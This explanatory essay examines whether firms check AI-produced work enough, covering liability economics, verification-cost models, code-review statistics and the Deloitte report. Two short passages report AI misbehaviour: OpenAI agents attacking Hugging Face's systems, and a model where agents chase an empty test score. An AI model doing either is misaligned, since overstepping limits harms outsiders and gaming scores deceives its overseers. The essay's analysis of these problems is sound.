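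Most of the identified losses in these claims came from business interruption, recovery, and ransoms or stolen funds. Liability to other people appeared in only 6.4% of claims, with a median cost of about $22,000, and fewer than 50 cases involved fines or penalties. Verizon warns that lawsuits can take years, so the true share of claims with liability costs is probably higher. In healthcare, liability made up 23% of known losses. Still, if breached firms regularly paid for the harm to outsiders, liability should be more visible in the claims.

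Losses also pass from a careless supplier to its customers. In 2024, 13% of known losses came from business interruptions that started with an outage at another company. The claimant and its insurer bore those losses, although the other company may have been the only one able to prevent them.

### How much should a firm spend to avoid a loss?

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend to protect itself. A breach would cost the firm L and has probability v if the firm spends nothing more on security, so its expected loss is vL. Spending more makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

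Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves relating security spending to the risk of a breach. For both, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss.

Suppose a breach would cost a firm $2 million and has a 20% chance of happening this year, so the expected loss is $400,000. The most the firm should spend on prevention is about $147,000. If every $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach, the firm should spend almost exactly that maximum, which would bring the chance down to 7.2%. If every $25,000 halves the chance, it should spend only about $87,000, because that would already remove most of the risk. If halving the chance takes $400,000, it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would reduce the expected loss by only 69 cents.

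The 37% limit can be derived from this example. The curve in it belongs to one of the two families and has the form

chance of a breach = v × e^(−kz)

where k measures how effective the spending is. The last dollar saves one dollar when z = ln(kvL)/k. If x stands for kvL, the firm is then spending a fraction ln(x)/x of its expected loss. That fraction is largest when x = e, where it equals 1/e.

The limit does not hold for every kind of protection. If a single product costing $300,000 removed the whole risk, the firm should buy it, even though the price is 75% of its expected loss.

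The answer also depends heavily on which average goes into the model. With a 10% chance of a breach, the $200,000 median from Cyentia's 2020 analysis gives a spending limit of about $7,400 a year, while the $19 million mean gives about $700,000. The typical firm in Romanosky's study spent around $200,000 a year on security, which is far above the first limit and well within the second. Neither comparison is a fair test of actual firms, because the model starts from the risk before any security spending, while recorded breaches reflect the risk that remains after it.

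The model's most important feature for explaining underinvestment is that L counts only the firm's own loss. Suppose the breach that costs the firm $2 million costs society $20 million in total. If each $100,000 spent on security still halves the chance of a breach, it would be best for society if the firm spent about $479,000, which would bring the chance down to 0.7%. A firm that follows the model will still spend only $147,000, which leaves the chance at 7.2%, about ten times the best level for society.

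### Equifax's bill

Equifax, which left a known flaw unpatched for two months in 2017, paid far more than a typical breached firm. By spring 2019 it had put its costs at about $1.4 billion, or roughly 40% of its 2017 revenue of about $3.4 billion. That share is about a hundred times the one in Romanosky's study.

The retailer Target suffered less from its 2013 breach, which exposed the information of 70 million customers. The breach had cost Target at least $291 million by May 2016, according to eWeek's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches*. This was about 0.4% of a year's sales, or $4 per affected customer.

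Equifax's bill comes to just under $10 for each of the 143 million people affected, and part of that money went on improving its own systems. Equifax bore about half of the breach's total cost if those people's uncompensated losses averaged $10 each, and about a tenth if they averaged $90.

If 13% of the people affected lost money, as in the survey that Romanosky cites, an average loss of $10 across everyone means that each of them lost about $77, and an average of $90 means about $690. Neither amount is implausible for identity theft, and both leave out the time people spent freezing their credit files and checking their accounts. So even for one of the most expensive breaches on record, it is hard to say whether the firm responsible bore most of the loss or only a small part.

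## What is the economic argument that AI work will go unchecked?

The most important quantity in a widely discussed model of AI work is the share of a loss that falls on the firm able to prevent it. That share is hard to measure even for Equifax. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI is cutting the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of checking it. They argue that firms will use unchecked work because other people bear much of the loss when it is wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do almost any intellectual task, though the three economists consider the exact threshold unimportant.

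MIT Sloan's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* illustrates the argument with computer code. An AI system can write thousands of lines in minutes, more than anyone can realistically review, and the code often ships anyway.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model ranks all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. The cost of automating task i is

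cost to automate = i / K

where K is computing power, scaled up by the knowledge available to the AI system. A firm automates a task if this costs less than paying a person. If a person costs 1 and K is 0.4, firms automate the easiest 40% of tasks. If K doubles, they automate 80%.

Checking has a different formula:

cost to check = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. Faulty code may fail within milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up can take years to fail. A firm pays for a check only if it costs less than the firm's checking budget, B. With a wage of $100 an hour, experience of 10 and a budget of $50, the firm can check any task whose result is known in under five hours. Computing power, K, does not appear in this formula, so adding more does not make checking cheaper.

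Catalini and colleagues use the two costs to sort work into four zones:

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | A short routine that a programmer can test on known cases |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | A huge AI-written code base that someone would have to audit line by line |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Mending a leaking pipe |
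| Pure Tacit | No | No | Choosing which start-up to back |

As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom two rows to the top two. Pipe repair would join the safe zone, and choosing start-ups would join the risky one. So more computing power doesn't necessarily lower the share of AI work that people can check. Suppose firms have automated 40 tasks out of 100 and can check 30 of them, or 75%. If they automate another 40 and can check 36 of those, the share rises to about 83%. Catalini and colleagues expect the share to fall, because AI agents are taking on longer jobs whose results take more time to appear.

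The paper summarises the danger as a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This is a poor measure because if machines can do half of all tasks and people can check only the other half, the gap is zero even though nobody can check any of the automated work. The paper acknowledges the problem and says the real risk comes from tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone, but it still uses the gap to predict how fast AI systems drift from what people want.

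The formula for checking costs also probably overstates how much work is too expensive to check, because it includes the cost of insuring the work as well as the cost of finding out whether it is right. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period until the truth comes out, since a checker is answerable for the work during that time and expects to be paid for it. But a lawyer can expose a false citation like the one in the Delaware brief in an afternoon by reading the cited decision, even if the citation might otherwise do harm for years.

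A firm can also choose not to use AI work that it cannot afford to check. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes that high checking costs make firms slower to buy work from AI agents. Whether a firm avoids such work or uses it unchecked depends on how much of the loss from errors it bears. Suppose AI saves a firm $80 on a task that a person would get right. The AI gets 2% of such tasks wrong, at a cost of $5,000 each, so the expected loss is $100 per task, and a check would cost more than the loss it prevents. A firm that bears the whole loss will give the task to a person. A firm that bears a tenth of it expects to lose only $10, so it uses the AI unchecked and expects to come out $70 ahead, while society as a whole loses $20. Firms that bear too little of the loss can therefore use AI too much as well as check it too little.

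### How far effort falls short

Let v be the effort a firm puts into checking and κ(v) its cost. Each further unit of effort costs more than the one before, so the marginal cost κ′(v) rises with v. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) argues that this happens because the first checks catch obvious errors, while deeper ones require the checker to redo calculations or consult an expert.

Suppose each unit of effort prevents a loss of b, and the firm bears a share ϑ of that loss. The firm keeps checking until

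κ′(v) = ϑb

The right amount of checking is where κ′(v) = b, because b includes everyone's loss. Since κ′ rises with v, the firm checks too little whenever ϑ is below 1. In the paper, b is how far AI agents have strayed from what people want, multiplied by how much work the agents do and by how much an extra unit of effort adds to the share of work that people can check.

The size of the shortfall depends on the shape of the cost curve. With κ(v) = kv²/2, the marginal cost is kv, and the firm chooses

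v = ϑb / k

Effort is then proportional to ϑ, the share of the loss that the firm bears. Suppose each hour of checking prevents $1,000 of loss and k is $50. The tenth hour then costs about $500 and the twentieth about $1,000. The right amount of checking is 20 hours, which cost $10,000 and prevent $20,000 of loss. A firm that bears half the loss checks for 10 hours, and one that bears a tenth checks for two.

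Society's gain falls by a smaller proportion than the hours of checking. At 20 hours society gains $10,000 after paying for the checks, at 10 hours it gains $7,500, and at two hours $1,900. In general, society loses a fraction (1 − ϑ)² of the possible gain. The first hours of checking are the cheapest, so raising ϑ from a tenth to a half is worth more than twice as much as raising it from a half to 1.

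None of this would hold exactly for real checking. If the errors that are easiest to catch are also the most damaging, b falls as effort rises, and the shortfall is less than proportional to ϑ. If even the first hour is expensive, a firm that bears little of the loss does no checking at all, just as a firm bearing less than 22% of the loss would skip the $20 check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who decides whether to give a task to AI and how hard to check the result. In that model, too, checking can stop suddenly, because a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can switch the worker from checking to not checking.

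Catalini has since applied the argument to AI developers. In an article that the software engineer Martin Fowler quotes (Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*), he discusses the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He blames the incentives behind the training, which scored the agents on capability but not on whether they left other people's systems alone. Fowler concludes that organisations that neglect verification must face legal, financial and, if necessary, criminal consequences, which in the model means raising ϑ.

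### Harm to outsiders and help to other firms

Raising ϑ may not be enough, because Catalini and colleagues' argument combines two market failures. A firm's errors harm people outside it, and its checking helps other firms by producing tools, precedents and safety knowledge. Even a firm that paid for all the harm from its own work would have no reason to consider the benefit to other firms when deciding how much to check.

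Suppose each hour of checking still prevents $1,000 of loss from the firm's own work, but also saves other firms $500. The right amount of checking is now 30 hours. Making the firm fully liable for its own errors would get it to do only 20. The paper says a planner would set ϑ to 1, but that is enough only if ϑ covers losses from everybody's work. Strict liability, one of the remedies the paper recommends, covers only losses from the firm's own work. To do the last 10 hours, the firm would need a subsidy or a way to charge other firms for what they learn from its checking.

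Other models treat the help to other firms separately. In *Cognitive Debt* (2026), everyone benefits from living among people who can scrutinise AI output. Someone who lets AI do their thinking loses practice, and considers the harm to their own future but not to everyone else. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. A company that builds a good benchmark captures only part of its value to society, so it invests too little in making the test valid. Liability for bad AI work would not directly change that, because the company that builds the test does not do the work.

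The paper's equation has a more basic problem. The model has a continuum of deployers, meaning so many that each is infinitely small, and the share of checkable work depends on their combined effort. No single deployer can change that total, so its own checking costs money and achieves nothing. It should therefore do none, even if ϑ is 1. The condition κ′(v) = ϑb holds only if each deployer acts as though everyone else's effort will rise with its own.

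With a limited number of firms, the problem is smaller but still serious. Suppose there are 100 equal firms, and an hour of checking by any one of them prevents $1,000 of losses spread evenly across the work of all 100. That hour saves a firm $10 if it is fully liable for its own work. With the same costs as before, the firm stops checking after 12 minutes instead of 20 hours. If checking worked like this, the shortfall would be far worse than the paper's equation implies, and liability would barely reduce it.

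Elsewhere the paper has a version that avoids the problem. Each firm chooses how much to spend on checking, which reduces its own unchecked output. A firm then checks more when it faces more liability or runs more agents, and less when its agents are better aligned. But here one firm's checking does nothing for the others, so full liability would be a complete remedy. Catalini and colleagues describe these parts of the paper as sketches and promise a full treatment later.

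Checks differ in how many people they help. A lawyer who reads the cases cited in a brief protects that brief and little else, so liability should give her roughly the right incentive. Software that detects invented citations helps every law firm that can get it. The argument that firms will check too little still holds despite the mistake in the equation, but we can't use the equation to work out how much of the shortfall liability would remove.

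### Where the next checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation will leave fewer people able to check. Experts learn by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is taking over that work. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model,

change in experience = routine work + practice − d × experience

where d is the rate at which experience is lost, for instance through retirement. Experience settles where the gains equal the losses, at (routine work + practice) / d.

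Suppose people spend half their time on routine work and none on practice, and lose 5% of their experience each year. Their experience settles at 10, as in the earlier example, where a firm could afford to check tasks whose results show within five hours. If AI halves the routine work, experience eventually falls to 5 and the limit falls to two and a half hours. Half of that decline takes about 14 years, so a firm that stops hiring juniors would save money long before it noticed a shortage of checkers.

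The evidence so far covers only the start of this process. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces work rather than assists with it. This fits the theory, but it can't show that there will be too few competent checkers in the 2040s.

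The equation also counts routine work and practice as sources of experience, but not checking. By that assumption, a junior lawyer who spends three years checking AI-written briefs against the cases would learn nothing from it, which is hard to believe. She might learn less than by writing briefs herself, but if she learns even half as much, the decline would be much smaller.

Another part of the paper undermines the claim that losing experience makes checking more expensive. It assumes that experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so an expert with twice the experience costs more than twice as much. More experience then makes a check more expensive, and losing experience would make it cheaper. The original conclusion can still hold if experts become so scarce that their wages rise anyway. The paper mentions this possibility, but its core model holds wages fixed.

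A shortage of juniors is a market failure only if the people who would gain from training them can't arrange to pay for it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) gives a reason they can't. Young workers have traditionally exchanged their labour for training. When AI lets senior staff do more on their own, juniors' labour is worth less to them. Juniors can't borrow to pay a mentor instead, because nobody can verify how much of the mentor's unwritten knowledge has been passed on.

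Catalini and colleagues hope that simulated practice can replace the lost work. The blogger thinkingaides doubts this in *Theory Slop*, because juniors on the job also learn professional norms and what it is like to be accountable for a mistake.

### Buyers who cannot see the check

Catalini and colleagues expect a market for lemons, in which cheap unchecked work drives out checked work, even though buyers might pay extra for checking. They assert this without deriving it, but it does follow, as with used cars, if buyers can't tell which work a firm has checked.

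A label saying that someone has verified the work helps only if it is hard to fake. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) considers a market in which AI can fake such labels convincingly. Buyers in that market can no longer tell real labels from fake ones, so both sell at the same price.

The result also requires that buyers don't learn from experience. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which sets out an experiment on choosing between good and bad AI systems, assumes this. People discover a system's quality after using it, but the market is so large that the discovery barely helps with their next choice. That may describe someone picking an app from thousands, but a bank that hires the same few consultants every year can learn more from experience, at least about errors that come to light. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also predicts that buyers will pay more for work with a credible record of how it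 was made, so the lemons outcome is not inevitable even by that paper's account.

### Models that reach different results

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, questions whether more checking always helps. The paper models firms whose AI agents pursue both the firm's profits and an empty score, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The more computing capacity the agents divert to the score, the higher the risk of a loss that hits every firm. Owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive.

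If all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, and the firms want more staff to complement it. This raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and gives the agents a stronger incentive to go back to maximizing the score. Extra verification therefore may not leave people better off, but they can benefit if all firms at once move a little money from AI capacity to verification.

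The firms in Pinter's model ignore the risk they impose on each other, so his result does not show that markets get this right. It suggests that the problem may be too much AI for the amount of checking, which also follows from the $80 example above. The wage effect is less relevant to ordinary mistakes because it requires an agent that weighs profits against its score, and an AI system that invents a court case is probably not responding to lawyers' wages.

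Checkers also reject some good work, a cost that Catalini and colleagues leave out. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) reports experiments in which checking and liability together reduced both defective and correct deliveries. Better inspection let more of the correct work through. Raising the stated fine did not steadily improve results, though the experiment never collected it. If a check wrongly holds back $200 of work one time in ten, it costs an average of $20 on top of its price, and a firm may be right to skip it.

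*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers a client who hires someone who may use a language model. The client then pays a fixed sum to verify the quality of the result, which reduces the client's profit but does not change the best contract. This finding offers limited reassurance because the paper assumes that the client always pays for the check and that the check always reveals the quality. The analysis applies best to work such as mathematics or code with good tests.

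*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) finds a reason for buyers to underinvest in verification even when errors harm nobody else. People use AI to improve work that is meant to show their ability, and a receiver, such as an employer, can invest in verifying that work. The company selling the AI tool can respond by improving its product, changing its prices or targeting different customers. A receiver who foresees this may invest less in verification than one who assumes the company's offer won't change.

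### Must people do the checking?

All the predictions in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* depend on the premise that checking takes human time. The paper partly makes this true by definition. When a machine can do a check, such as running a test on code, the paper reclassifies the check as ordinary production. Verification then includes only the checks that machines can't yet do. That category will always need people, but it could shrink, and the model doesn't establish how fast. The paper considers using AI systems as checkers, but assumes that they share the blind spots of the systems they check.

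*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) directly challenges the premise. It describes one engineer working with a fleet of AI agents whose mathematical claims all had to pass a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The engineer measured the costs and found that machine verification was economical at the speed AI works, and that the output wasn't usable without it. He is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that other people would get the same result. A proof also shows only that the work meets its specification, so someone still has to decide whether the specification is right. Even so, the cost of checking this kind of work can fall as computing power improves, which the formula w × t / S rules out.

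Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, enjoyed the paper's ideas but wondered whether it was "theory slop" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*). He said the economic theory seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument, and that parts read like AI-generated text, though there was no way to know. The paper credits four AI models for their help. Its equations contain errors, which weaken it whether a person or an AI wrote them.

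The blogger thinkingaides, who also used AI to draft the criticism, makes a more substantial objection. If AI systems become as capable as the paper expects, they should be able to check their own work, and the shortage of human checkers would no longer matter. This is a fair point about the distant future, but a system could be excellent at a task and still pursue something other than what its user wanted, so its approval of its own work would mean little. The shortage could also be serious for years before such systems exist.

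According to thinkingaides, the paper also overlooks professional licensing. Lawyers, doctors and engineers sign off on their work, and using AI output without checking it could end their careers. Licensing surely raises the share of the loss that a professional expects to bear. But the Delaware lawyer was licensed and still filed a brief without verifying the citations, at a cost of $2,500.

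## Is AI-produced work being checked today?

Software is the best place to look for an answer because programmers leave records of how they check each other's work. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it joins the main code. The system logs who did what and when, whereas there is rarely a record of whether a consultant, for example, opened the articles she cited.

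These records can show that people check less than they used to. They check too little only if the skipped checks were worth their cost, and the decline fits the economic models only if some of the losses fall on people other than those who skipped the checks.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity as the number of pull requests per engineer merged into the main code each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happened, using the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

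The average developer at the company opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. By comparing developers before and after they took up AI, and allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.5-fold. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Because more people were submitting code as well, the company's total volume rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing it rose only 1.5-fold.

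The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one other person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts the human shares into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
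| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People at this company were therefore reviewing more, but the number of changes that no colleague looked at rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read a good change carefully or not read it at all, and the log doesn't show which.

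AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review into the main code than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments but no extra rounds of revision, so people don't seem to have been more careless when they did review AI code. But reviewers had a queue, and some reviews took much longer after the surge. Before it, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the worst point and was still around 73 in 2026. The company recovered its overall speed by letting more changes skip human review, and towards the end it let some through on AI review and automatic approval.

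A code change that nobody has read may still have been checked well. Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, said in July 2026 that he no longer read his AI agents' code and relied on a battery of tests instead, though he has since retreated somewhat from that position. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) admits to recoiling at this at first, then remembering that reading code never caught every mistake either. Replacing an expensive check with a cheap one was sensible if the company's AI reviewers catch most of what a colleague would have caught.

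The company's target may have led staff to review less than the company itself would have wanted, even leaving aside its customers' interests. The target counted finished pull requests, so an engineer who spent an afternoon finding a flaw in a colleague's work added nothing to it.

### What a revert rate can't show

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already merged into the main code, fell slightly. It didn't rise for developers who adopted AI. If hurried review had let in a lot of bad code, there should have been more reverts, so this is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

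The lower revert rate is weaker evidence about harm, because harm to customers depends on how many bad changes there are. Reverts per developer increased about 1.4-fold, while pull requests increased 1.8-fold. A developer who used to make two reverts in every 100 pull requests would now make 2.8 in every 180. The revert rate would fall from 2% to 1.6%, but there would be 40% more bad changes.

Somebody also has to notice a problem before they can revert the change that caused it. Engineers will notice a broken login page within the hour, but a security flaw may do nothing visible until an attacker finds it. With fewer people reading the code, the flaw is less likely to be found before then.

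Engineers often repair a bad change instead of undoing it, so He and colleagues also looked for repairs. Within a week of an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra fixes came from a busier author rather than a worse change. The test misses repairs made by someone else or after two weeks. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than other work, but the records don't show whether the bugs were old or newly introduced by AI.

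The company sells software that other businesses use to support their own customers, so its mistakes could easily hurt outsiders. The study shows less human checking per change, but it has no data on outages, breaches or customers' losses. It doesn't establish whether there was too little checking or, if there was, who would bear the losses.

### Is review what holds software back?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Some of the data came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools.

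Developers who used every generation of AI coding tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) but only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install). Demirer and colleagues think human bottlenecks, such as reviewing pull requests, explain the gap.

If they are right, that would be evidence against the idea that checking has lapsed, because work piles up waiting for review only when people require review before release. But they did not measure time spent on review, and their results suggest that much of the gap has another cause. The table shows the increase at each stage for two kinds of tool.

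| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Review normally starts when a developer opens a pull request. With autocomplete, the gain had already shrunk to 11% by then and was still 10% at release, so review could have reduced it only slightly after that. With agents, review could account for some of the drop from 65% to 20%, but so could a fixed release schedule, if a project that releases a new version every month now puts more changes into each one. Review might also reduce the gain earlier, if programmers don't submit changes that they know nobody has time to read.

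The paper's case for bottlenecks rests on a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A, the next stage grows by

1 / ∛(0.75/A³ + 0.25)

The 0.75 is the weight on the earlier stage's output. The cube reflects how poorly extra output substitutes for human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 54% more files changed, close to the observed 51%. Even an infinite amount of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. The formula also fits the later stages fairly well. But Demirer and colleagues use the same two numbers at every stage, so the fit doesn't show whether review is a tighter bottleneck than deciding what to build or testing it.

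They also looked at what happened to the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months went from about 79% to 86%. An app that almost nobody uses usually can't do much damage, so its maker may be right to skip an expensive check. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where a mistake could matter more, and it doesn't measure losses.

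### When strangers submit the code

Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes, and the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. Someone with an AI tool can now produce a proposal in minutes and leave a maintainer to work out whether it's any good. A Linux Foundation survey found that the largest projects receive the most "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output, and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

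Here the submitter does little of the work of checking, and if the maintainer skips the check, the project's users bear much of the loss from a flaw. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human pull requests within the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones got no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. The finding would matter more if it covered only changes that maintainers accepted, because a pull request that they ignore or reject without review does users no harm.

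*On Autopilot?* (2026) is more concerning. It found that most pull requests people wrote with AI also closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds of all such pull requests came from people who owned none of the code they were changing, and their changes got through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. When people worked without AI, outsiders waited longer than core members. One would expect maintainers to be most careful with contributors who know the code least, though outsiders may have submitted smaller and safer changes.

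A larger comparison suggests that a few people account for much of the unreviewed AI code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. Someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

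To see how weighting can do that, suppose nine people submit ten AI-written changes each, and colleagues review 80% of them. A tenth person submits 110, and colleagues review 30% of those. Only about 53% of all the changes are reviewed, but the average of the ten contributors' review rates is 75%. The contributors the paper calls fleet operators resemble the tenth person. The review rate for their work was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, and it later fell below 30%.

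Open source fits the economic argument better than the software company does, because someone who submits a change loses little if the review is long or the change is bad. But none of these studies documents a case in which an unreviewed change harmed a user.

### How often AI-written code is flawed

Checking is worth more when there are more flaws to find. The security company Veracode has tested more than 100 AI models on programming tasks that can be solved securely or insecurely. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the average model produced secure code 56% of the time, about the same as in 2025. Nearly all the code compiled, meaning a computer could turn it into a working program.

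The latest round, in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of them. Models built for programming did no better than general ones, and the average pass rate for Java tasks was 30%.

Veracode sells tools that find and fix such flaws, so it benefits if the results worry people. Its tests also didn't ask the models to write secure code, and nobody reviewed or scanned the code afterwards, as a careful company would. Every task gave the model a chance to introduce a security flaw, which most ordinary code doesn't, so the 44% failure rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary code would be flawed.

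We can't work out how much checking is worthwhile from a flaw rate alone, even an accurate one. Take the $20 check from the earlier example, which catches 90% of errors, and suppose 44% of outputs contain a flaw that costs $5,000 if an attacker uses it. If attackers used every flaw, a check would prevent an average loss of $1,980, and a firm that bore just over 1% of that loss would buy it. If they used one flaw in 100, the check would prevent only $19.80, so even a firm that bore the whole loss shouldn't buy it. Veracode's tests don't measure how often attackers use the flaws or who bears the loss when they do.

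Surveys get a little closer to actual losses. Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026) surveyed 450 security leaders, developers and security engineers in Europe and the US. Of these, 20% reported a serious incident linked to AI-generated code and 49% a minor issue. Aikido, too, sells security software. Some respondents may work for the same companies, and people can't always tell whether AI wrote the code that failed. The incidents happened at the respondents' own organisations, which presumably bore part of the cost, but the results don't show how much fell on customers.

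### What security teams say about review

The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Of these, 58% reported shipping code faster than security review can keep up, and 82% think that relying too heavily on AI tools weakens developers' security skills.

The gap may be widest for code that nobody on the team wrote. Programs depend on packages of other people's code, which in turn depend on further packages. In the survey, 60% said AI tools had increased the number of outside packages they used, while 16% said the opposite. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that teams review these indirect dependencies only about half the time. Abby Kearns, who wrote the article, runs ActiveState, which helped to pay for the research and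 sells vetted open-source packages. One suggestion she highlights is to get packages from a vetted source.

These figures can hide the burden of checking. The Linux Foundation found that AI tools sped up security work by 17%, but that false alarms from scanners added 30% to workloads. A team might turn down another round of scanning because it is tired of false alarms. In the survey, 28% blamed delayed fixes on the risk of breaking something and 22% on a lack of time. Those are ordinary problems for the team itself. But the answers don't rule out that teams put off fixes because someone else would bear the loss, since few people would admit that in a survey.

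Only 30% of the teams surveyed had someone in charge of AI threats. Of these teams, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the rest. The difference might mean that a modest investment in staff would pay off, or that the organisations that created the role already cared about security.

Other surveys support this, though they have similar conflicts of interest. Black Duck, which sells tools for scanning code, surveyed 831 software engineers and operations staff and concluded that bottlenecks in development and review largely cancel out the time AI saves. *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a third of security leaders still rely on people to review code before launch. The other two-thirds don't necessarily launch code unchecked, since many will use automated tools.

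ActiveState has also estimated that engineers at large companies spend an average of 139 hours a year correcting or reworking AI-generated code, according to Goodtech's *Code généré par l'IA* (2026). At $100 an hour, that would cost a company with 100 engineers about $1.4 million a year. If the estimate is roughly right, companies already bear a substantial part of the cost of bad AI code, because their own engineers spend time fixing the errors they find. That gives companies good reason to catch those errors early, so the economic argument mainly concerns errors that they release without noticing.

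### The Deloitte report

Other kinds of work leave fewer traces, so the evidence comes largely from mistakes that became public, such as invented citations in court filings. Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government is a useful example because the missing check, looking up the references, was so simple. Suppose the report had 150 references and a junior employee needed ten minutes to look up each one. At $200 an hour, those 25 hours would cost $5,000, less than 2% of the $290,000 fee.

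Deloitte's own potential losses could have justified paying for that check. If Deloitte had to refund $50,000 when caught with false references, the check would break even at a 10% chance of getting caught, even without counting the embarrassing headlines. The actual refund was the last instalment of the fee. So bearing only a small share of the loss is not an obvious explanation for Deloitte's failure. More likely, Deloitte misjudged the risk, or nobody on the project was assigned to look up the references.

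The department didn't catch the errors before it published the report either, although it was the buyer and had its own reputation to protect. It may have assumed that a firm charging that much had already checked the work. If so, this would be an example of free-riding on someone else's check.

Some of the loss did fall on taxpayers, who got back only part of the fee, but there is no evidence that any jobseeker lost money because of the errors. The case is good evidence that nobody did a cheap and worthwhile check, but much weaker evidence that this was because others would bear the loss.

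It also can't show how common such lapses are, because we hear about a report when its references turn out to be false, but almost never when somebody has checked them. And it doesn't show how much more people would check if mistakes cost them money.

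## How does wrong AI work differ from an insecure product?

Deloitte lost part of its fee over the invented references, whereas a software vendor rarely pays anything when hackers use a flaw in its product to break into a customer's systems. Wrong AI work also differs from insecure software in other ways, some of which make firms more likely to check too little and some less likely.

### Who gets hurt

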